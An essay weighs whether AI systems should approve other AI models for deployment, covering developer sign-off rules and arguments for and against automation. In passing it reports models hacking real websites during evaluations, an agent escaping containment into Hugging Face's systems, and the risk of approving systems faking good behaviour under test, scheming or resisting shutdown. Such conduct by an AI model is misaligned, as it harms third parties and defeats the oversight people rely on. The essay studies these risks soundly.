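# Should AI systems be allowed to approve other AI systems for deployment?

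## What a deployment sign-off is and who gives it today

Companies that build large AI models test them before deployment. They check whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, whether it follows instructions, and whether its safeguards hold up under attack. Testing cannot eliminate all risk, so someone has to decide that the evidence is good enough to deploy the model. This decision, called the sign-off or clearance, permits deployment and accepts the residual risk (the risk that remains after testing and safeguards) on behalf of the organisation.

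Deployment can be external, to customers and the public, or internal, to the developer's own staff, who may use a model to write code and run experiments on its successors. These are separate decisions, so the public may never see the most important sign-off. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed a model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it appears to be more powerful than the company's best released model, and Anthropic does not plan to release it. Anthropic does use it internally. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for the released Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the newsletter writer thezvi.

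People give these clearances today. AI systems do a growing share of the work that leads up to them, and could in principle give the clearances too. We call an AI system that does this the approving system, and the model awaiting deployment the candidate system. The question is most interesting if we assume that the approving system judges evidence as well as the best human panel would, because any reason not to let it decide must then be something other than a lack of skill.

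### Evidence, judgement and acceptance

Approving a model involves three acts. Someone produces evidence by running tests and audits, someone judges whether that evidence supports a conclusion about the risk, and someone accepts the remaining risk on the organisation's behalf. A small team can do all three in an afternoon, which is perhaps why people often talk about them as one. Accepting the risk requires a mandate from the organisation, whereas the other two acts require skill.

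Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's protocol for severe risks, separates assessing risk from deciding whether to accept it. Staff first test what a model can do without safeguards, then assess the risk that remains with safeguards in place. The last step is the "risk acceptance determination".

Judgement and acceptance were visibly separate in a 2026 case. In February Anthropic published a Risk Report arguing that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report with access to some unpublished material from Anthropic. "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion," METR (2026) wrote in the original version of its review. One difficulty, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, was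 that most of the autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic based its finding mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Claude Opus 4.6 was already in public use by then. METR could find the argument inadequate, but it had no power to withdraw the clearance, and a favourable review would not have cleared the model either.

Accepting a risk is an act of authority because no measurement can settle whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every expert agrees a candidate system has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that kills 5,000 people. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) would count a disaster of that size as "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The expected toll is 0.05 deaths a year. Someone who looks only at that average might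 release the system, while someone who gives extra weight to catastrophes, or who minds that the people at risk never agreed to bear it, might refuse. More tests would not resolve their disagreement, which is about how much risk a company may impose on others and in exchange for what.

The developers' own rules allow for this. Anthropic commits to explaining in its Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Google DeepMind writes of "balancing safety with innovation" and takes competitors' models into account. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the company may conclude that its own release adds little risk. The same system, with the same test results, could therefore be rejected in March and approved in June because a rival had released such a model in between.

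People could fix the acceptable level of risk in advance, say by clearing every candidate system whose estimated risk falls below some number, and measurement would then settle each case. Any serious proposal to automate the sign-off has to rely on such a rule, but whoever chose the number would hold the authority. The large developers do not have such a rule today. Anthropic writes in its current policy that it cannot specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's staff make that finding by "holistic judgment", and Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. The written thresholds are not fixed either, and thezvi expects developers to change or get around a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless. An AI system given the sign-off today would therefore have to exercise discretion.

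People who hold discretion over other people's safety usually owe an account of how they use it. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to others who can judge it and impose consequences. A company that publishes its full reasoning has explained itself, but it is not accountable in this sense if nobody can assess the reasoning or do anything about a bad answer. In its review, METR provided judgement but could impose no consequences beyond some damage to reputation.

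Consequences tend to be the weakest part of a sign-off. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Rohan Sharma (2026), who works on international AI standards, asks what happens when a safety team wants a delay and the sales team has already promised delivery. He proposes that if anyone overrides a pause, the company should record who did it and why before the release, and that management should face clear consequences for going around a safeguard. His test for investors is whether the authority to say no would remain if the company missed a revenue target.

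### Who decides at the leading developers

Anthropic has the most explicit rules. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on a page updated on 2 December. Internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which colleagues, and usually outsiders, criticise. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting deployment plans.

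Ordinarily, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with the right to elect a majority of that board, learn of the decision after the two officers have made it. But when the case for going ahead rests heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to dangers that other companies' AI systems pose anyway, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. This exception makes sense if acceptance is an act of authority, because the marginal risk argument could excuse almost anything, and Anthropic requires more than two executives to accept it.

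Outside reviewers only advise. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to demand an external review of a Risk Report and has had to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust had not requested a review of the August report, which thezvi thought was a mistake. A full external review is compulsory only when the report covers models that can automate AI research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. Sharma points to another gap and says investors should ask how management, the board and the Trust would resolve a disagreement.

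Risk Reports appear every three to six months, not with each release, so the decision to clear a model often relies on an earlier assessment. For example, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on its tests of the model, Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had already rated as very low, and that Opus 5 showed no new worrying traits. When Anthropic deploys a significantly riskier model internally between Risk Reports, it has 30 days from recognising the risk to publish an analysis.

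Whoever has the authority to approve a release can also withhold it. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause under his own name in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), so it is clear who is responsible for the decision. Amodei also wrote that outside evaluators with employee-like access had begun work inside the company.

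OpenAI divides the roles more sharply. Its framework dates from April 2025. When OpenAI (2026) published a companion document on its legal obligations in May 2026, it wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Staff compile a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and, where the model may be dangerous, a Safeguards Report on what will contain it. The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, which OpenAI says assesses the residual risk and advises on "whether it's safe enough to deploy". The group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stricter conditions.

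The decision belongs to OpenAI's leadership, which can approve or reject what the group recommends. The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the leadership and oversees major releases. OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit that the committee has the authority to delay a release until the company has resolved the safety concerns. On paper, one body judges the evidence, another accepts the risk, and a third can stop the release. Executives may still approve a release that their own safety experts advise against, or block one that the experts support.

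Google DeepMind's process is the least clear. Under version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, a model that has reached one of the listed danger levels can be released only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable. The same rule applies to high-risk internal uses of models that could speed up AI research or undermine human control. For the most dangerous capabilities, staff must also supply a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for its intended use. The framework does not specify who sits in the governance function or who could overrule it. Elsewhere, Google (2026) names Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the update overall but calls its governance section thin and finds limited external accountability.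 That criticism seems fair, since an outsider can learn which forum approved a Google model but would struggle to learn which person is accountable for it.

### How much of the evidence AI already produces

Software has long run the tests. At OpenAI, every model that falls under the framework goes through "scalable evaluations", automated tests that approximate a dangerous capability. OpenAI decides beforehand what score on each test would signal a possible problem. Human experts check whether the automated results hold through "deep dives", which are slower studies such as laboratory trials or expert attempts to misuse the model. OpenAI says it relies on automation because it now releases models too often for people to study each one in depth.

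AI systems have since taken on work that used to require human ingenuity. Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would test its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It had built an automated system and compared it with the bounty programmes it ran on its biological weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September. Anthropic judged the comparison itself, but AI systems are clearly taking on more of this work.

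AI has also begun to comment on the evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, the part of the report about models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Claude raised the concern that a company which knows how it will measure good behaviour may end up training for the measure, a weakness that thezvi also saw in the report.

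The sign-off process has limits. Anthropic ran evaluations in which a model had unintended open internet access, 141,006 times by thezvi's account, and in three incidents a model hacked real websites. The company found out only through a large retrospective review, which it began after similar trouble at OpenAI. It then raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and explained in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the incidents had made it more uncertain. Anthropic had already admitted in February that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

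In its policy, Anthropic anticipates a stage when AI systems do much of the research and analysis behind risk assessment and may also be good at deception. It writes that analysts should then consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence.

### A ladder of automation

The possible arrangements form a ladder, on which each step hands a little more of the decision to software.

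1. A person decides with the help of AI tools. OpenAI's scalable evaluations fit here: automated tests flag a possible danger, and people work out what it means and what to do.

2. AI drafts the evidence. Anthropic's automated red-teaming system searches for the jailbreaks itself, and people decide with its findings in front of them.

3. AI recommends and a person ratifies. Claude's review of the August Risk Report comes closest, since it is an AI system's opinion on the safety argument, addressed to people who must decide. It stops short of a recommendation to release or withhold a model.

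4. AI decides and a person may veto. A developer could let every clearance take effect after twelve hours unless the responsible officer objects. None of the decision rules that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published provides for this, although developers already use something like it to approve changes to code.

5. AI decides alone. This is full automation: the approving system's decision takes effect without any human decision on that case.

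The largest step on the ladder is probably the one from ratifying to vetoing. When an officer must ratify a release, their distraction or absence delays it, but when they can only veto it, the model is deployed unless they object.

An organisation need not use the same level of delegation for every release. People could decide on new flagship models and let an AI system approve small updates, which would be a form of limited delegation. Developers already review small changes less closely. OpenAI ordinarily requires no further safety measures for a model derived from one below its danger thresholds, unless it has reason to suspect a significant jump in capability. Google DeepMind repeats its full capability assessment only after a substantial modification. Developers therefore release many versions based on a decision that people made about an earlier one.

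In a hypothetical case of full automation, a developer finishes training a new model late one evening. Automated tests run for several hours, and shortly before two in the morning the approving AI system receives the complete test record, which covers what the model can do, how its safeguards stood up to attack, and how it behaved when it seemed to be unobserved. The approving system reads all of it, more thoroughly than any committee would have time to. It concludes that the residual risk is acceptable and approves the model for deployment. Customers are using the model by three o'clock, and the staff find out when they arrive for work.

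Nobody at this company examined the candidate system before its release or decided to release it. Some months earlier, the board had decided to install the approving system and let its clearances take effect. One view is that this is enough, because the board accepted the risk of every later clearance in advance, much as it accepts the risk of decisions it delegates to employees. The opposite view is that nobody can accept a risk on behalf of others without knowing what it is, and the board could know nothing about a model that did not yet exist.

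Suppose the approving system cleared a model that should have stayed in the laboratory. The system can give its reasons, and outside experts can judge them. It is much less clear who should bear the consequences. The engineers who built the system did not choose to release this model, the officer who would once have signed was asleep, and the board can point to a record of excellent decisions up to that night. Anyone who wants to automate the sign-off has to show that this uncertainty is tolerable, or that the board is answerable because of its earlier decision. The case for requiring a named human on every clearance depends on showing that the officer, if woken at two in the morning, would have contributed to the decision as well as signing it.

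## The case for letting an AI system give the sign-off

Hardly anyone publicly argues that an AI system should approve frontier models, the most capable ones, without a human deciding each case. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all leave that decision to people. Anyone making the case for full automation therefore has to draw on people who argue for something close to it. Some are safety researchers who expect to hand their own work to AI systems. Others want software to license AI for use in hospitals and power grids. And some people at the leading laboratories expect AI to take over far larger decisions than releasing a product.

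### The dispute of November 2026

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November 2026, brought these laboratory employees to wide attention. Mills reported that some Anthropic staff believe humanity will hand authority to AI systems far more intelligent than humans, and that in many cases it should. Proponents compare the choice to self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less, or not at all.

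Mills also collected past remarks by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February Amodei told the *New York Times* that where lives and safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He has also said there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than AI would.

Amodei replied the same day. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He said he opposes AI governing society but often favours AI completing a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times pointed out in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026)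 that he did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

Rival executives had already argued the opposite. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future", and at a conference that month he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". In Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Amodei accuses unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

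None of these statements was about release decisions, and Amodei's distinction does not settle who should make them. Assessing the evidence on a candidate system looks like a task, while accepting a risk on the public's behalf looks more like governing. But Amodei also said that developers may need to slow or stop deployment when AI helps to build the next generation of AI without adequate human supervision. An AI system that approved its developer's next model for internal research would come close to that situation. On the sign-off, Amodei is probably closer to Altman and Wang than the quarrel suggests.

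Five days later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people and demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, which amounts to a new series of sign-offs. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their post does not specify who would check that developers follow the rules.

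Many of those who expect a handover to AI do not welcome it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation a "silent consensus" and rejects it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. An employee of a large AI laboratory told Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", only better than everyone dying. The case for automating a sign-off has to rest on what an approving system could do better than an executive, not on a forecast that a handover will happen.

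### Deferring to whoever knows more

People already rely on expertise they lack, as when patients take medicines they could not analyse or courts ask engineers to explain why a bridge fell. If people should defer to whoever is likely to decide best, and an AI system becomes the best judge of which AI systems to deploy, they should defer to it. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, defends a broad version of the first premise. It argues that, on several plausible views, a way of making decisions is desirable because the decisions are good, whether or not it includes democratic input. Forethought has much bigger decisions in mind than a product release, but someone who accepts the claim for those would find it hard to reject for deployment approvals.

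The volume of evidence is another reason to let an AI system give the sign-off. Reading the records of the 141,006 Anthropic evaluations with unintended internet access would take one person 11,750 hours, or about six working years, at five minutes per evaluation. People can read a sample instead, but if software chooses the sample, they depend on it to pick out what matters.

The objection to the argument from expertise is that knowing more about a risk is a reason to be believed about its size, but doesn't give anyone the right to accept it for others. A surgeon, for example, knows far more than the patient and still has to ask for consent. Defenders of automation can answer that the board accepted the risk when it delegated the decision, but then they need an argument about delegation as well as expertise.

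The comparison with self-driving cars is also weak because cars build up a record quickly. Suppose an approving system has cleared *n* models and none of them should have been held back. If its true rate of false clearance were *p*, and the cases were independent, the chance of this clean record would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of roughly 3/*n*. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one clearance in 1,000 is false, the system would need about 3,000 correct clearances in a row. A developer that cleared 50 models a year would need 60 years, while a large fleet of cars can complete 3,000 trips in a day. The same arithmetic applies to human panels, though, and no panel has a record of 3,000 releases either.

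Safety researchers have tried to specify when deference would be justified without such a record. Under one standard, developers may hand a job to AI agents that are more trustworthy than the people they replace and more capable in every respect that matters to the job. Trustworthy here means that the agents will remain as safe as they appeared in tests until the job is done. Because the standard compares agents with people, it accounts for the failings of human overseers, who leak secrets, make mistakes and learn to ignore alarms.

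Capability is the easier half to check. Developers can work alongside the agents for months, or withhold a year of published research from their training and see whether they rediscover it. Trustworthiness is harder because an agent might behave well only while it believes that someone is testing it. Researchers suggest several grounds for trusting it anyway:

- Evidence that the agents are not faking good behaviour, together with tests that resemble the real job.
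- Automated checks, such as agents that monitor one another, which would hold even if some agents were hostile.
- A large body of AI research on whether to hand over, done under human supervision and thorough enough that more work would be unlikely to change the answer.
- Rewards and penalties that give the agents reasons to behave at least as safely as staff do.

Ryan Greenblatt's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, February 2026) considers a much larger handover, in which AI systems would do virtually all the work of building their successors and making them safe. They would also make the strategic decisions, including whether to build and rely on more capable AI, which is close to a sign-off. Greenblatt would give AI that decision only if it met demanding conditions. The systems must not be scheming, that is, secretly working against the people who rely on them.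 They need good judgement on questions where feedback is poor and people cannot check the answers. They must also be corrigible, meaning they accept correction and shutdown through an official human channel, and remain so through the equivalent of decades of human work.

Greenblatt would begin with systems roughly as capable as top human experts, because he expects more capable ones to be harder to align. He tentatively puts the chance of success above 90% if the first systems are good enough. But he writes that rushed developers probably could not be confident of meeting any particular standard, and that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks". He would much prefer that developers had more time, but thinks full deference is probably their best strategy if they cannot get it. Even under full deference, people would keep control of long-run questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth.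 His position is therefore weak support for automating the sign-off today, but it shows that someone who takes the dangers seriously can favour it in some circumstances.

Both sets of conditions raise a problem in training. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that people judge to be good. If those people cannot tell a sound safety argument from a merely persuasive one, they may reward persuasiveness, and an approving system trained this way could be least reliable on the cases that human reviewers find too hard. Assuming that the approving system matches the best human panel sets this problem aside, but a developer would have to solve it.

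### One standard for every case

Two expert panels can disagree about the same test record, and the same panel can be stricter in a quiet month than in the week before a launch. An AI approver could apply a single written standard to every system it reviews. If fairness and predictability require treating like cases alike, that consistency is an advantage even when the AI's judgment is no better than the panel's.

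Saparning (2026) takes the idea furthest in *AI Deployment Authorisation*. He complains that auditors of AI systems use different methods, so their findings are hard to compare, and that audit reports are not binding. He proposes an AI Deployment Authorisation Score, a machine-readable licence to use a specific AI system for a specific purpose in a specific jurisdiction, for example a diagnostic model in a European hospital.

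The applicant supplies a bundle of evidence, including test results, attempts to break the system, and plans for monitoring it. Software checks that every required item is present and that nobody has altered it. The deployment then receives scores from 0 to 100 on five dimensions: risk (R), alignment with human goals and professional norms (A), externality, or effects on third parties (E), human control (C), and auditability (T). The default rule for high-risk uses is:

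approve if min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ, and otherwise deny,

where τ stands for the thresholds that apply in that jurisdiction and field. Suppose every threshold is 70 and a deployment scores 92, 88, 81, 64 and 90. The 64 for control is enough to sink it, however good the other scores are. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must reach the threshold too, so a control score of 74, give or take 6, would also fail.

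A successful applicant receives a digitally signed, time-limited certificate that hospitals, insurers and regulators can check. If an update or an incident pushes a score below its threshold, the certificate lapses automatically.

Under the scheme, people set the thresholds, but a rule issues the authorisation without a human signature if the evidence is complete and the scores are high enough. This is the highest level of automation. If evidence is missing or invalid, the policy may send the case to human reviewers or simply deny the application. A certificate can require a "mandatory human veto", but this appears to cover what the licensed system does in use, not the decision to license it.

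Saparning reports no trial of the scheme, and its specification has gaps. He defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, but under his rule a higher score makes approval easier, so the rule only makes sense if a higher score means less risk. More seriously, he does not explain how to turn evidence about a system's alignment into a number, a step that involves most of the judgement. If an AI system supplied the number, the score would depend on that system's discretion, but an outsider might mistake it for a measurement.

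Developers would also have a strong incentive to train for the score. Saparning expects this, which is one reason he sets a separate threshold for each dimension and lets regulators raise the thresholds once they notice gaming. That helps with known tricks, but less with a danger that the standard's writers did not foresee, because a uniform standard would miss it in every case until someone noticed. Different human panels might miss it too, but one dissenting member could raise the alarm. On the other hand, correcting a single standard corrects every later decision, and retraining dozens of panels is much slower. Consistency therefore seems most valuable for routine, familiar cases and least valuable for a new flagship model.

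### No bonus tied to the launch

An executive who approves a release may own shares that will rise because of it, and works with colleagues who have promised it to customers. An AI system that approves releases has no shares, career or bonus, and loses nothing if a release is delayed. The safety team in Sharma's example would no longer have to win over a manager with a revenue target. The argument assumes that money distorts human sign-offs and that an AI system would escape the distortion.

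The first premise is plausible but easy to overstate. Constantin reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after an AI agent broke out of a restricted test environment, and that OpenAI said this came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic's pause in November came less than two weeks after it sold shares to the public. Executives do sometimes refuse to go ahead even when refusing hurts their business, although outsiders can't count how often they have given in.

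The second premise is much weaker. The approving system has no stake in the launch, but its owner does, and the owner writes its instructions, chooses its training and can replace it. Even without interfering with the system, the owner could get an approval by running it repeatedly. Suppose the system refuses a borderline candidate in 80% of runs. If the owner runs it five times, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. The owner can then keep the approval and discard the refusals. It would be more awkward to ask a human officer the same question five times in an afternoon.

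A safety officer can also resign, talk to a regulator or tell the board what happened. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states have served human interests partly because they could not function without human participation, and that this protection weakens as AI replaces people. Their argument is about whole societies, but it also applies to a company. A chief executive who needs a safety officer's signature has to keep that officer's cooperation, but no longer needs it once the company's own software gives the sign-off.

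Defenders can repair the argument by moving control of the approving system from its owner to an outside body. That body could hold the instructions, record every run and forbid the developer to switch to a more lenient model. Saparning's scheme partly does this, since it records which version of the rules applied to each case and lets insurers and regulators withdraw an authorisation. With these protections, an approving system might well resist pressure better than an executive. But much of the resistance would come from the outside body, which could also protect a human officer from dismissal.

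### Reasoning that outsiders can re-run

When an AI system approves a model, investigators can save the evidence, the instructions and the exact version of the approving system, then run the decision again, with one fact changed if they choose. They can't rerun an executive's decision, and if they ask her a year later why she approved a model, her answer will depend on what she remembers and on how the release turned out.

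Testers can also alter the case. They might remove the developer's name, add a note that the launch is tomorrow, or plant a serious fault in the test record. They have found a bias if the launch note turns a refusal into an approval, and a blind spot if the fault makes no difference. Altered cases could also help with the shortage of real decisions, since a tester can write 3,000 of them without waiting 60 years for as many real ones. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt describes a similar advantage: experimenters can control what information an AI system has and compare how well different ways of reasoning perform, which they can hardly do with people.

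The system may recognise that a test record is artificial and behave differently than it would in a real case, which would make these experiments less informative. Greenblatt expects behavioural tests to help improve AI systems but not to provide high levels of assurance, partly because the most important decisions are too large or too dangerous to rehearse.

The written reasoning may also become less informative. Researchers can now read a model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem. At the same conference where Altman spoke, Brockman said that more powerful systems can increasingly do complex work without writing out their steps in such detail, according to InternetUA's *Небезпечна ідея. Сем Альтман виступив проти передавання контролю над майбутнім ШІ* (2026). He thinks OpenAI will therefore need new ways to monitor them. Investigators could still re-run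 a decision with different facts to see what the system decides, but they would have to infer why.

Even with these limits, inspectability is probably the best argument for using AI in a sign-off, because outsiders could test the decision-maker before anything goes wrong. But this benefit does not require the AI system to have the last word. A developer could log, re-run and test a system that only makes recommendations, and a person could then decide. This arrangement would also provide most of the benefit of greater knowledge and a uniform standard. Resistance to pressure does require the AI system to have the last word, because the sales team can still pressure an executive who can overrule it. Unless human signatures add nothing or take too long, the case for full automation depends mainly on resistance to pressure, and that argument fails wherever the company that wants the launch also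 controls the approving system.

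## The case for keeping a named human who answers for the decision

Some people's reasons for wanting a named person to decide would remain even if the approving system judged every candidate as well as the best human panel and an outside body controlled it, so that no sales team could pressure it. They think that someone must answer for a clearance and that the people exposed to the risk must be able to challenge whoever accepted it. They also fear that a company could not take back the power to approve systems once it had given it away.

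### Answering for a clearance

When a safety officer approves a model, she tells other people that they can rely on it and promises to answer for it if that turns out to be wrong. Her promise is worth something because the board can dismiss her, an injured customer can sue her, and her peers can stop trusting her. A company can retrain, restrict or switch off an AI system that approves models, but none of this threatens anything the system has a stake in.

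DeBardeleben (2026) calls this difference "accountability asymmetry" in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, imagines an AI agent rescuing a failed physics simulation. The quickest fix may be to loosen a tolerance or drop a diagnostic, which lets the run finish but hides the sign that the physics has gone wrong. A scientist knows that doing this could damage her career, which restrains her before she acts. The agent may predict the harm to the project just as well, but it has no career to damage, and engineers can only correct it afterwards.

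Even if an AI system judges models as well as the best human panel, it will sometimes approve a bad one, and the people harmed will want somebody to answer for the decision. Deterrence matters less for such a system, because it doesn't need the fear of dismissal if it is never inclined to approve a model it knows is bad.

*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey of the field, includes a proposal to give AI agents limited legal personhood, so that they could make contracts and bear legal responsibility. The approving system itself could then be legally responsible for its decisions. Its developer could endow it with an insurance fund, and injured people could sue it. That would compensate them, which matters, but the money would be the developer's. Giving the system something of its own to lose would be riskier. DeBardeleben warns that a system with strong incentives to preserve itself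 might resist shutdown or conceal defects to protect its authority. An approving system with such incentives would have a reason to hide its false clearances.

A better reply is that the company remains answerable whoever signs. Nobody holds an autopilot to account, and we regulate the people who build and use it. DeBardeleben thinks this is partly right, and his own argument depends on it. But he argues that liability affects what a system does only through the company's choices about how to deploy it. Unless the threat of a lawsuit leads the company to put controls in place beforehand, liability determines who pays but doesn't prevent the bad decision. Liability is also limited because a company whose model caused what OpenAI calls severe harm might be unable to pay. A named officer could pay far less, but the prospect of ruin might make her careful.

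DeBardeleben concludes that people should often govern autonomous AI as they govern critical infrastructure, and should not treat it as a moral actor that can take the blame. His example is an incident in July 2026, when an agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. DeBardeleben objects to calling the agent "rogue", because it was still pursuing the task it had been given. OpenAI had told it to attempt advanced attacks, had reduced its tendency to refuse, and had relied on containment that failed. He proposes ordinary engineering remedies, such as narrow permissions, permanent logs, a way to undo changes, and a rule that whatever proposes an action must not be its only approver.

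On this view, the controls on an approval should depend on what it allows to happen and how hard that is to reverse. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, though it cannot undo the harm the model has already done. It cannot recall a model that the public has downloaded. But DeBardeleben would accept "human or independent-system" approval for sensitive actions. His paper therefore supports keeping people in charge of the whole arrangement, but gives only limited support to requiring a person's signature on each release.

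### The responsibility gap

The philosophical worry about automated decisions is older than today's AI systems. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would cause harms for which nobody could fairly be responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among alternatives.
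2. With an ordinary machine, someone has this control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she accepts responsibility by using it. If the machine departs from the manual, its manufacturer is responsible.
3. Nobody writes the rules by which a learning machine acts. The machine acquires them from examples and experience, and its makers can neither read them directly nor predict what it will do in every new situation.
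4. So neither the maker nor the operator has enough control over some of the machine's actions, and it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for those actions.
5. Society will keep using such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the work. Some harms will therefore have no responsible person behind them.

Suppose the 2 a.m. clearance in the earlier example was wrong. The engineers could not have predicted the error, and neither the safety officer nor the board knew that the model was ready. The approving system had access to all the facts and produced the decision, but it cannot bear responsibility, so on Matthias's account nobody can be held responsible.

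A skilled approving system makes fewer false clearances, but its skill doesn't make anyone answerable for those that occur. Matthias considers a similar case, in which lifts learn the traffic patterns of an office building. One lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. It may be true that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, but that doesn't settle who is responsible for this one.

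Matthias's argument applies only partly to an AI system that approves other systems. Several of his machines keep learning while in use, which is partly why their makers cannot predict what they will do. A developer could stop its approving system from learning and test it at length before relying on it. The system's reasons would still be hard to work out from its internal workings, but the developer would have more control over it than the makers of Matthias's lift have over theirs.

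Matthias's machines also work where no human could take over. One diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas that have no senior pathologist. Matthias rejects the suggestion that an expert should verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because the machine is meant for places without experts. The developer in the example, by contrast, has an expert who is at home and can be reached by phone. If nobody is responsible for the release, it is because the company chose to arrange it that way, and it is natural to hold the company's directors responsible for that choice.

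### Answering for the decision to delegate

Some philosophers think this is enough to show that there is no responsibility gap. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that technology does not create one. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises the argument: if we can trace responsibility to people, there is no gap; if we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target of blame either, then the demand that someone be responsible was mistaken, so there is still no gap.

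The first half of this is persuasive for the sign-off. Danaher discusses an argument by the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, illustrated with hospital managers who must divide a budget among treatments. They would be responsible for the result if they divided it themselves, and it is hard to see why they should escape responsibility by choosing a machine to do it. A board that installs an approving system is in much the same position, and can answer for it as a manager answers for a procedure. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) similarly argues that policymakers should place responsibility on the humans who configure an AI agent, so that firms cannot use the agent's autonomy to avoid it.

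The second half is less persuasive. Kiener (2024) points out in *AI and Responsibility* that a responsibility gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. The movements of the planets leave no such gap, because nobody needs to be responsible for them. But when a company exposes strangers to a danger for its own purposes, those strangers have good reason to expect someone at the company to answer for it.

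Kiener denies the gap for a different reason. He argues that too many people are responsible. He starts from a case by Bernard Williams in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous to dismiss the death as bad luck. The driver owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he took every care and is sorry. In Kiener's view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that type, even if she was not at fault and could not have foreseen it. After a false clearance, the engineers, the testers, the officer who designed the process and the directors who adopted it could all meet this condition.

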